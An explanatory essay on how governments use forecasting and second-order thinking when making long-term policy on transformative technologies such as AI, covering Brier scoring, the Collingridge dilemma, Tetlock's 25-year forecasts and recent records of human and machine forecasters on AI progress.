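# Prediction and second-order thinking in long-term policymaking about transformative technology

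## What prediction and second-order thinking mean for a government

A government draws on both prediction and second-order thinking when it makes lasting decisions about a powerful new technology. Prediction means judging how likely future events are, while second-order thinking means tracing what a decision will set off beyond its intended result, especially through people's responses to it. For example, a ministry that plans to subsidise a new kind of power station has to judge what electricity will cost in twenty years. It also has to work out what mining companies, rival generators and voters will do once the subsidy exists.

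Prediction and second-order thinking have largely separate histories. Research on prediction developed around economics, weather and intelligence analysis, while indirect consequences were taken up by environmental law and by technology assessment, the study of a technology's direct and indirect consequences to inform public decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most pressing case for both. However, much of the evidence about how well either works comes from nuclear proliferation, environmental regulation, intelligence and pandemic planning, where enough years have passed to compare what officials expected with what happened.

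### Forecasts, foresight and scenarios

A forecast states how likely a specified event is by a specified date, precisely enough for someone to check it later. An example is "There is a 30 per cent chance that British unemployment will exceed 8 per cent in some month before the end of 2030." *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on science, includes the sentence "AI could cause significant labour displacement by 2030." This is not a forecast, because it gives no probability and no threshold for "significant", so nothing that happens by 2030 could show it to be wrong.

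The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many forecasts. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters also have to beat the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. An expert's forecasts of coups add nothing if they are no more accurate than forecasts based on the historical frequency of coups.

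Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures, usually without probabilities, so that decision-makers consider a wider range of outcomes. Its best-known product is the scenario, a coherent account of one possible future that can be used to test a policy. The Government Office for Science wrote five for AI. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks. The office describes the scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and declines to estimate how likely any of them is. It wants departments to take a draft policy, assume each scenario in turn is true, and see where the policy would fail.

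Writers on foresight often define it by contrast with prediction. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, distinguishes it from forecasting models, which project past trends using a fixed view of how the system works and become less reliable as the world changes. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, goes further and argues that predictions close off the future by presenting it as fixed. These criticisms apply to a single projected trend line but poorly to probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance also gives a 70 per cent chance that it won't happen, and can estimate the chance that a trend will break. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Pérez-Ortiz counts among the tools of foresight the work of superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.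 The remaining difference is accountability. Forecasters can be judged on how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. Writing scenarios builds no such record, because scenarios are not presented as likely, so an office that produces only scenarios cannot use scores to learn whether its judgement is good.

### Steps, delay and intention

A first-order effect is the direct result of a decision or technology, usually the one its makers intended. A second-order effect follows from a first-order effect, often through people's responses to it. Effects further along the chain are usually called "higher-order". For example, a more efficient engine burns less petrol per mile, which is a first-order effect. Driving then costs less, so people drive more, and this second-order effect undoes up to a third of the fuel saving, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

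Discussions of indirect effects often conflate three things that vary independently: the number of causal steps, the delay before an effect appears, and whether anyone intended it. Builders valued asbestos because it does not burn, and workers who breathed its fibres developed cancers, often decades later. These cancers were a first-order effect, even though they were slow and unintended, because the fibres caused them directly and nobody had to change their behaviour first.

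A bank run is the opposite case. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, in California, announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and on 10 March regulators closed it. Depositors, rather than the loss on the bonds, emptied the bank. They reacted first to the news and then to one another, so an effect at least two steps removed from the announcement arrived within forty-eight hours.

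Widening a road produces both fast and slow responses. Journeys get faster at first, as the planners intended, but drivers who used to avoid the road at busy hours soon return. Over the following years, households and firms move further out because the journey has become bearable. The added traffic, which engineers call induced traffic, eventually cancels some or all of the time saved. In *Technology Assessment*, the economist Guy Black (1971) remarked that highway engineers routinely forecast the traffic on widened roads and that their errors were notorious. He did not give the reason, but drivers' responses are an obvious candidate.

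The number of steps depends on how one counts them, and one could split the asbestos case into fibre, inflammation and mutation and call the cancer a third-order effect. A more useful rule is to start a new step where people or institutions respond to what has already happened. Prediction is different at that point because people learn, bargain and evade, whereas asbestos fibres keep behaving as they did before. The record of risk management fits this rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places dangers that run through known flows of material or energy among those that societies have handled best, and dangers that depend on behavioural, social or political responses among the hardest. The rule has exceptions, because some chains have two steps with no human response in them. For example, chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, and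 the thinner layer let through more ultraviolet light.

Black instead defined the two orders by intention. His first-order effect is the goal that an agency seeks, and his second-order effects are "unwanted and unlooked-for by-products". This definition is common, but it causes problems even in his own paper. There, a job-training programme leads to a fall in welfare spending, which counts as a second-order consequence although the agency would welcome it and might use it to justify the programme. The definition also does not fit a carbon tax, which raises the price of petrol so that people will burn less of it. The drop in consumption comes second in the causal chain but is the purpose of the law. In what follows, therefore, "second-order" refers only to an effect's place in the causal chain, and delay and intention are separate facts about it.

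The habit of sorting effects by intention comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, he asked why people who act with a clear aim so often get a different result. He named ignorance and error; a desire for the immediate result so strong that the actor ignores other effects; values that require an action regardless of its consequences; and public predictions that change the behaviour they describe, which are a problem for any government that publishes forecasts. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results must be bad, and later writers have built on this point. *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research* (Benbya, Strich and Trieu, 2025) describes a 1991 scheme by Baert that sorts unintended consequences into desirable, undesirable and neutral.

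The American space programme did much to spread the phrase "second-order consequences" in technology policy. The law that created NASA in 1958 listed long-range studies of the benefits and problems of space activity among the agency's objectives. In 1962, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Space Exploration and Society*, NASA gave the Academy a grant to study how mobilising so much money and so many scientists might affect American life, intentionally or not. One of the resulting books compared the space programme with the railroad. Another, *Social Indicators* (1966), proposed statistics to measure how well a society is doing, not only how much it produces, and reasoned that nobody can detect a change in something that isn't measured. The third, *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, dealt mainly with how to anticipate,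 detect and measure such effects.

Real chains of consequences are longer and more tangled than the textbook cases. In the National Academies' *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an American expert panel described "spiraling chains of derivative consequences" that often converge with consequences from quite different sources. The panel quoted an account of one such chain. Car ownership let businesses and better-off families leave the old city centres, while poverty and restrictions on where black Americans could live kept others from following the jobs. As a result, unemployment persisted in the inner cities even though the economy as a whole did well. An engineer studying only the car would not have foreseen this, because it also depended on poverty and housing restrictions.

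Such chains are hard to forecast because each link adds uncertainty. If each of four links has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. They still regularly surprise governments because a large policy has many possible side effects, and at least one may be likely to occur even when officials are right to think each one unlikely. If there are twenty independent side effects, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

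Prediction and second-order thinking also depend on each other here, because someone has to think of an effect before anyone can estimate its probability, and a minister needs those probabilities to choose among the possible effects. Black saw that the probabilities often depend on what the government does, so an analyst should give the decision-maker a separate set of forecasts for each policy under consideration. For example, how a bill would change employment matters more to a legislator than what will happen to employment overall.

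### The Collingridge dilemma

A transformative technology is one whose effects on society are comparable to those of industrialisation or electricity, which reorganised factories, homes and cities. Calling a young technology transformative is a forecast, because most of its effects are still to come. A government that legislates for AI as a transformative technology is therefore acting on a forecast.

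David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called these problems the prediction horn and the control horn. His example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Changing the car's design and use would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once the problems were obvious, few people could do much about them.

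A technology becomes harder to control over time because other technologies come to depend on it, so that changing one means changing many, and because firms, workers and customers gain a stake in keeping it. This may happen faster with AI than it did with the car. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to about 800 million. Many legislatures take longer than that to pass a major act.

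Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite Collingridge's statement of the dilemma far more often than they engage with the argument behind it. Taken literally, the dilemma implies that control is impossible, which history refutes. Croy objects to its claim about prediction, because knowledge comes in degrees. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908, because so much about cars was already familiar. Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge, that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes even without knowledge of the particular technology. A forecaster would call this reasoning from base rates.

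Technologies do not always become harder to control as they spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that with familiar pollutants, the politics often get easier as the problem grows. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, then cleaned them up once the scale of the harm was beyond dispute and engineers had shown that cheaper controls would work. Civil aviation and nuclear power achieved good safety records differently, through redundant safeguards in a fairly small number of closely watched facilities. But the same article lists AI among diffuse, weakly defined technologies, whose risks depend heavily on how people use them and whose regulators struggle to define what they are regulating.

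The control side of the dilemma seems to hold more firmly for the uses of AI than for the building of the largest systems. The National Academies panel thought that a technology developed through a few massive investments, as power reactors were, gives governments an early means of control that they never had with cars or television. The Government Office for Science expects the most advanced AI to remain in the hands of a few large companies towards 2030, which would give governments such a means. It also expects many capabilities just behind the frontier to become widely available commodities, which would weaken that control.

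### The case for building both capacities

The argument that governments should invest in prediction and second-order thinking has six premises, but its advocates rarely state all of them.

1. Important effects of a transformative technology come late or indirectly.
2. Control over the technology gets harder with time.
3. Forecasts beat simple alternatives, such as base rates or the extension of a trend, at the range that policy needs.
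4. Analysts can find indirect effects in advance.
5. Governments have, or can build, bodies that do this work.
6. The findings change decisions.

If all six premises hold, a government that neglects prediction and second-order thinking gives up benefits it could have had. Knowing a technology's effects early is urgent only if late and indirect effects matter and the technology also becomes harder to control. If control stays easy, a government can wait for the effects to appear and then correct them. If every important effect appears immediately, ordinary evidence is enough. Whether anyone can know the effects early depends on premises 3 and 4, and either can fail without the other. For example, a government might forecast unemployment well but never think to ask about the side effect that ends up mattering most.

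The later premises are empirical, and people have doubted them since the field began. In 1971 Black noted that elaborate forecasts of American national output had done worse than simply extending trends, and asked how much hope there could be of predicting unexpected effects when the planned ones so often failed to occur. On premises 5 and 6, *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that formal technology assessment and environmental impact assessment (an official estimate of a project's environmental effects before it goes ahead) have rarely informed collective decisions about risk in advance, and have often become mere procedure. But Black wrote before anyone had run large forecasting tournaments, and some assessment offices may have done better than this general verdict suggests.

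If the evidence went against premises 3 and 4, as Collingridge expected, governments could follow his proposal to keep their decisions easy to reverse. This is close to what is now called adaptive policy, in which a policy is written with planned reviews or conditions under which it changes. Croy replies that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some estimate of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, so even a strategy designed to avoid prediction needs some.

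Premise 5 refers to bodies because an individual adviser, however gifted, leaves with the minister. An institutional tool is a standing body, duty or procedure that produces forecasts or traces consequences whoever is in office. The United States gained one with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. As Black explained soon afterwards, a federal agency could not lawfully proceed with a programme under the Act until it had studied the programme's environmental effects. Such tools differ a great deal in what they achieve, and the answers to five questions show most of the difference.

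1. **Who must do the work?** A duty that falls on a named office is harder to neglect than a general invitation to think ahead. It also matters whether that office wants the project, since an agency may keep quiet about side effects that could cost it approval, as Black warned.
2. **By what method?** Outsiders can examine a stated procedure and repeat it. They can do neither with an unexplained expert opinion.
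3. **Does anyone check the results later?** Black found widespread faith in predictions and hardly any rigorous examination of whether they came true.
4. **Do the results reach the decision?** A study can arrive after the vote, or arrive in time and go to people with no power to act on it. *The Futures Toolkit* advises officials to involve decision-makers throughout the work instead of handing them a final report, and the Government Office for Science concedes there that proving afterwards that foresight changed anything is hard.
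5. **Does the body last?** An office that a new government can close in an afternoon will seldom still be there when the slower effects arrive, and few people will remain who remember what it predicted.

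## How accurate forecasts are, and how far ahead they reach

Forecasters have a good record up to about a year ahead, and there is firm evidence that their forecasts beat simple alternatives over that range. But a law on a transformative technology may stay in force for thirty years, and there is very little evidence that forecasts do better that far ahead, only one small study and many old predictions that nobody can properly score.

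### Scoring a forecast

Suppose one analyst gives a bill a 90 per cent chance of passing and another gives it 60 per cent. If the bill passes, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails, they are (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The bolder analyst does better by 0.15 if the bill passes and worse by 0.45 if it fails, so the bolder forecast scores better on average only if bills like this one pass more than three times in four. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Without such a rule, a government official may shade a forecast towards whichever mistake would be less embarrassing.

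The Brier score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About a fifth of the events that a forecaster gives 20 per cent should occur. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't. If two out of ten countries will have a coup, an analyst who gives every country 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and the forecasts would not help anyone decide which embassy to evacuate. The analyst's average score is 0.16. A colleague who gives 50 per cent to four countries, including the two that have coups, and zero to the other six is equally well calibrated but has better resolution, which lowers the score to 0.10.

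Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a standard formula to separate these skills:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the forecaster cannot change it. The colleague has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of 0.06, so the colleague's score is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

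Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable because some events are more uncertain than others. If one event in twenty happens, a person who gives every event a probability of zero scores 0.05, which is better than a skilled forecaster can expect on close elections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive when the question is whether the sun will rise. A score is informative only when compared with other scores on the same questions. These can come from other people or from a mechanical rule, such as assuming that nothing will change, extending the recent trend, or always giving the base rate.

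The Brier score also penalises missed catastrophes only lightly. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.81, a modest gap given that one probability is ten times the other. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, separates them more sharply, at 4.6 and 2.3. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it where the worst cases are extreme, because society has more to fear from a missed cataclysm than from many small errors.

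### Small risks over long periods

Small yearly risks become large ones over the life of a long-lasting policy. If an event has probability f in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 5 per cent chance of happening at least once in a five-year parliament, and a 63.4 per cent chance over a century. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war, without claiming that its yearly risk is 1 per cent. People who intuitively estimate the risk over a century often add the yearly figures and get 100 per cent, or average them and get 1 per cent. Averaging is probably the worse mistake for a legislature, because a risk that looks negligible in every annual budget never seems to justify spending.

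The formula requires a constant risk, but the risk from a new technology may grow as it becomes more capable or shrink as safeguards improve. Even if the risk is constant, going 25 years without the event does little to show whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or 3 per cent. The chance of going that long without it is 78 per cent at the lower risk and still 47 per cent at the higher one.

### Up to five years ahead

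The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran an early large test of political experts' forecasts between 1987 and 2003. Experts gave probabilities for events mostly one, three or five years away, such as whether a ruling party would keep its majority or a country's growth would speed up. Specialists struggled to forecast more accurately than educated people from other fields, or than base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

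Kokotajlo (2019) gives a harsher summary of the results in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writing that many experts did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers exaggerated the failure, and deny that the study showed experts to be no more accurate than chimpanzees throwing darts. Even by their account, a ministry would have lost little accuracy on those three subjects by relying on historical frequencies. The more accurate experts tended to draw on many small pieces of knowledge and to doubt grand theories, while the less accurate applied one big idea everywhere with great confidence.

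IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, then ran a much larger test. From 2011 to 2015, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mainly about geopolitics. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The answers would be known in more than a month but less than a year. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10 and 90 per cent, so it was hard to score well by stating the obvious.

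The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. It averaged their forecasts and moved the averages closer to 0 or 100 per cent, reasoning that each person holds only part of the evidence. According to figures from the project's leaders that Kokotajlo quotes, its Brier score was 60 per cent lower than the control group's in the first year and 78 per cent lower in the second. It beat rival university teams by 30 to 70 per cent. It also did 25 or 30 per cent better than a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where professional analysts with access to classified information bet on the outcomes.

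The tournament's version of the Brier score added the squared gaps for every possible answer, so a yes-or-no forecast scored twice what it would under the formula above. On that scale, random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year. The best individual scored 0.14, about what a person would score by being 93 per cent sure each time and right 93 per cent of the time.

Selection, teamwork and training all contributed to the gains. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70 per cent of them kept that rank the following year, far too many for luck to explain. The researchers also gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in probability and common biases, which improved accuracy in all four years. Comparing the case with similar past cases, which is how one finds a base rate, was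 the only technique from the training whose reported use had a significant positive correlation with success.

Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a still wider gap from a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. But most of the project's forecasts ran for only one to six months, as Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, points out. A regulator deciding how to license a new technology needs to look much further ahead. The tournament showed that selecting forecasters, training them and averaging their forecasts improve judgement on the short-term questions a crisis desk handles, although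 the intelligence agencies did not adopt these methods as routine afterwards.

More recent evidence covers a wider range of subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. The collective forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as predicted. The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, where governments most need accurate forecasts.

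### Ten to twenty-five years ahead

Experts have published long-range predictions for generations, but a reviewer for Open Philanthropy who looked for lessons in the old forecasts concluded that there was little to learn from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no measure of reliability. Others were precise enough to score, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370.

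Precise forecasts could still be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the actual number disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so readers cannot tell a confident mistake from a reasonable gamble. Without a poll or trend line from the same date, nobody can work out how hard the questions were. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, and as far as the reviewer could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies later checked whether the forecasts were right.

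This is why the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected are valuable despite their small number. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last forecasts could be checked in 2022. One set of questions asked whether each of about twenty countries, including Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Brazil, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The other set, asked only in 1997, was about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right. A question about who would be the American president in 25 years would be too hard, and one about whether Iceland would build a bomb would be too easy.

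Averaged over all three periods, their results were:

| Subject and group | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

On nuclear weapons, both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution, meaning they were better at picking out the countries that went on to test a bomb. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the other group. They also beat the base rate, even though the researchers had calculated it using outcomes that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

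Specialists did slightly worse than non-specialists at forecasting border changes, though chance could easily account for the gap. Both groups still beat the base rate, but as they forecast further ahead, their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. A likely reason is that building a bomb takes years of work at reactors and enrichment plants, which a specialist can follow. Borders often move after a war or the collapse of a government, and these events depend on the way many different groups respond to one another.

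The study is weak evidence for any general rule. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Most spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. They had to answer on a scale that rose in steps of 10 per cent, rounding down anything closer to zero than to 10. As a result, 65 per cent of answers were zero, and the answers don't distinguish a forecaster who saw a 4 per cent risk from one who saw none.

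The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because no others on the lists became declared nuclear powers. Someone who understood South Asia and Korea could have scored well without being good at long-range forecasting in general. The researchers tested how robust the result was by considering how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. A wider arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya would have narrowed the lead without removing it.

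In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 11 per cent within 25 years and the others at 18 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but a single outcome cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. For the whole century, the specialists gave 40 per cent and the others 42. If the risk stayed the same in each 25-year period, the specialists' 11 per cent would compound to about 37 per cent over a century, close to their own estimate, while the others' 18 per cent would compound to about 55 per cent, well above theirs. However, group averages are only a rough guide to what each member believed.

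These results show that some people can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but a legislature can't use them to determine whether forecasting AI will be more like forecasting nuclear proliferation or more like forecasting borders. Tetlock also gave his forecasters a list of countries and a clear event to look for, whereas a young technology will have many effects that nobody has thought of yet.

### Forecasts about AI

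The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and a fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability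 of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The errors on AI therefore did not come from a general habit of underrating new technology. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI and less accurate on these two climate questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

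Individual superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change is accurate for such questions, but a government that relied on it would have no warning of change.

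The institute also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve more trust. It found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. If a minister's advisers disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, the minister cannot yet use their short-run forecasting records to decide whom to believe.

Forecasters did better on AI benchmarks over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the responses. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, generally for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7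 per cent. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 per cent and the best system reached 82 per cent. Epoch AI attributes part of that error to respondents who did not extend the existing trend.

The same people were less accurate about what AI would do outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. They also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did.

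One possible reason is that revenue and public concern are second-order effects, which depend on how customers and voters respond, whereas a benchmark score follows directly from how a company builds its model. Epoch AI suggests a simpler reason, that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects. Both explanations may be true, and a handful of questions over a single year is too little evidence to choose between them.

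The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a longer study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes its monthly surveys, which began in June 2025, of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024, while the public expected 10 per cent. Most of the panel's forecasts cannot be checked until 2030 or 2040.

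An early result again suggests that forecasters were too cautious. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures these rapidly growing time horizons, had already credited a new Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

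The panel's experience also shows that the meaning of a forecast depends on how the question is worded. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute first reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of that scenario. Readers objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55 per cent of the vote may have a much higher than 55 per cent chance of winning the election. The institute then corrected its report.

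Another question was when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20 per cent for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 40 per cent for 2030 but only 2 per cent for 2027. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication.

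That waiting period can make a score misleading to a legislator who sees nothing else. If a solution by AI were published in 2026, the panel could not count it before 2028. Mayland's 2 per cent for 2027 would then get an excellent Brier score even though AI had solved a problem the year before. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites as an example of forecasters underestimating AI.

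Forecasters disagree about why they keep underestimating AI, and Astral Codex Ten sets out two explanations. One is that AI's abilities tend to rise together, so misses on many different tests may amount to a single mistake and be weak evidence about the next few years. The other is that starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, which works best elsewhere, works badly in a field changing this fast. The second explanation looks stronger now, because forecasters were still too cautious in 2026, after several years to correct themselves.

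### Machine forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, usually by searching for news and data and combining the estimates of several language models. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares them with professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, by 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026, however, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both humans and AI systems.

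On a different test, ForecastBench, several AI systems have become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's own work, though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old human forecasts is fair. Wilson's comparison avoids that problem and still found a tie.

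Machines also greatly reduce the labor of forecasting. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An agency that had the budget for a panel on only a few major questions could now get forecasts on every clause of a bill.

This success is all in short-range forecasting. The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* resolved between January and May 2026, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Fast research helps greatly with such questions because recent news and data already contain much of the answer. A twenty-year forecast depends more on events that have not happened yet, which research cannot find. These systems have no long-range forecasting record. One proposed test is to remove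 all knowledge of modern events from a model and then have it forecast them.

Legislators also tend to ask what will happen if they pass a particular law, which is harder to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional forecasts in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead legislators about a law's effect. If governments usually regulate a technology after a serious accident, accidents will be more common in countries that regulate, and a forecaster can correctly predict more of them "if the law passes" even though the law prevents some. Researchers are studying the difference between what such forecasts predict and what a law causes using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.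 Whether skill at the game carries over to real legislation is unknown.

### What a legislature or agency would have to do

To learn from forecasts, a public body must first write questions that someone can later answer. A legislature considering a bill on self-driving taxis, for example, could use the question the expert panel asked, which was what percentage of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 would use vehicles at or above a defined level of automation. "Will autonomous vehicles become common?" would be too vague. The share was 0.27 per cent in late 2024, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 20 per cent.

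Mayland still checked whether the body that defines the levels might change them, and whether companies other than Waymo, the source of the starting figure, would publish enough data. A legislature, unlike an outside forecaster, can solve the data problem by requiring operators to report the figure.

The body should then collect separate judgements and combine them, usually by taking the median. Combining forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, and in Tetlock and colleagues' study averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, where random error was largest. Adding more forecasters does not always help. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten. It is sensible to choose forecasters by their past accuracy, at least for questions similar to those they were scored on.

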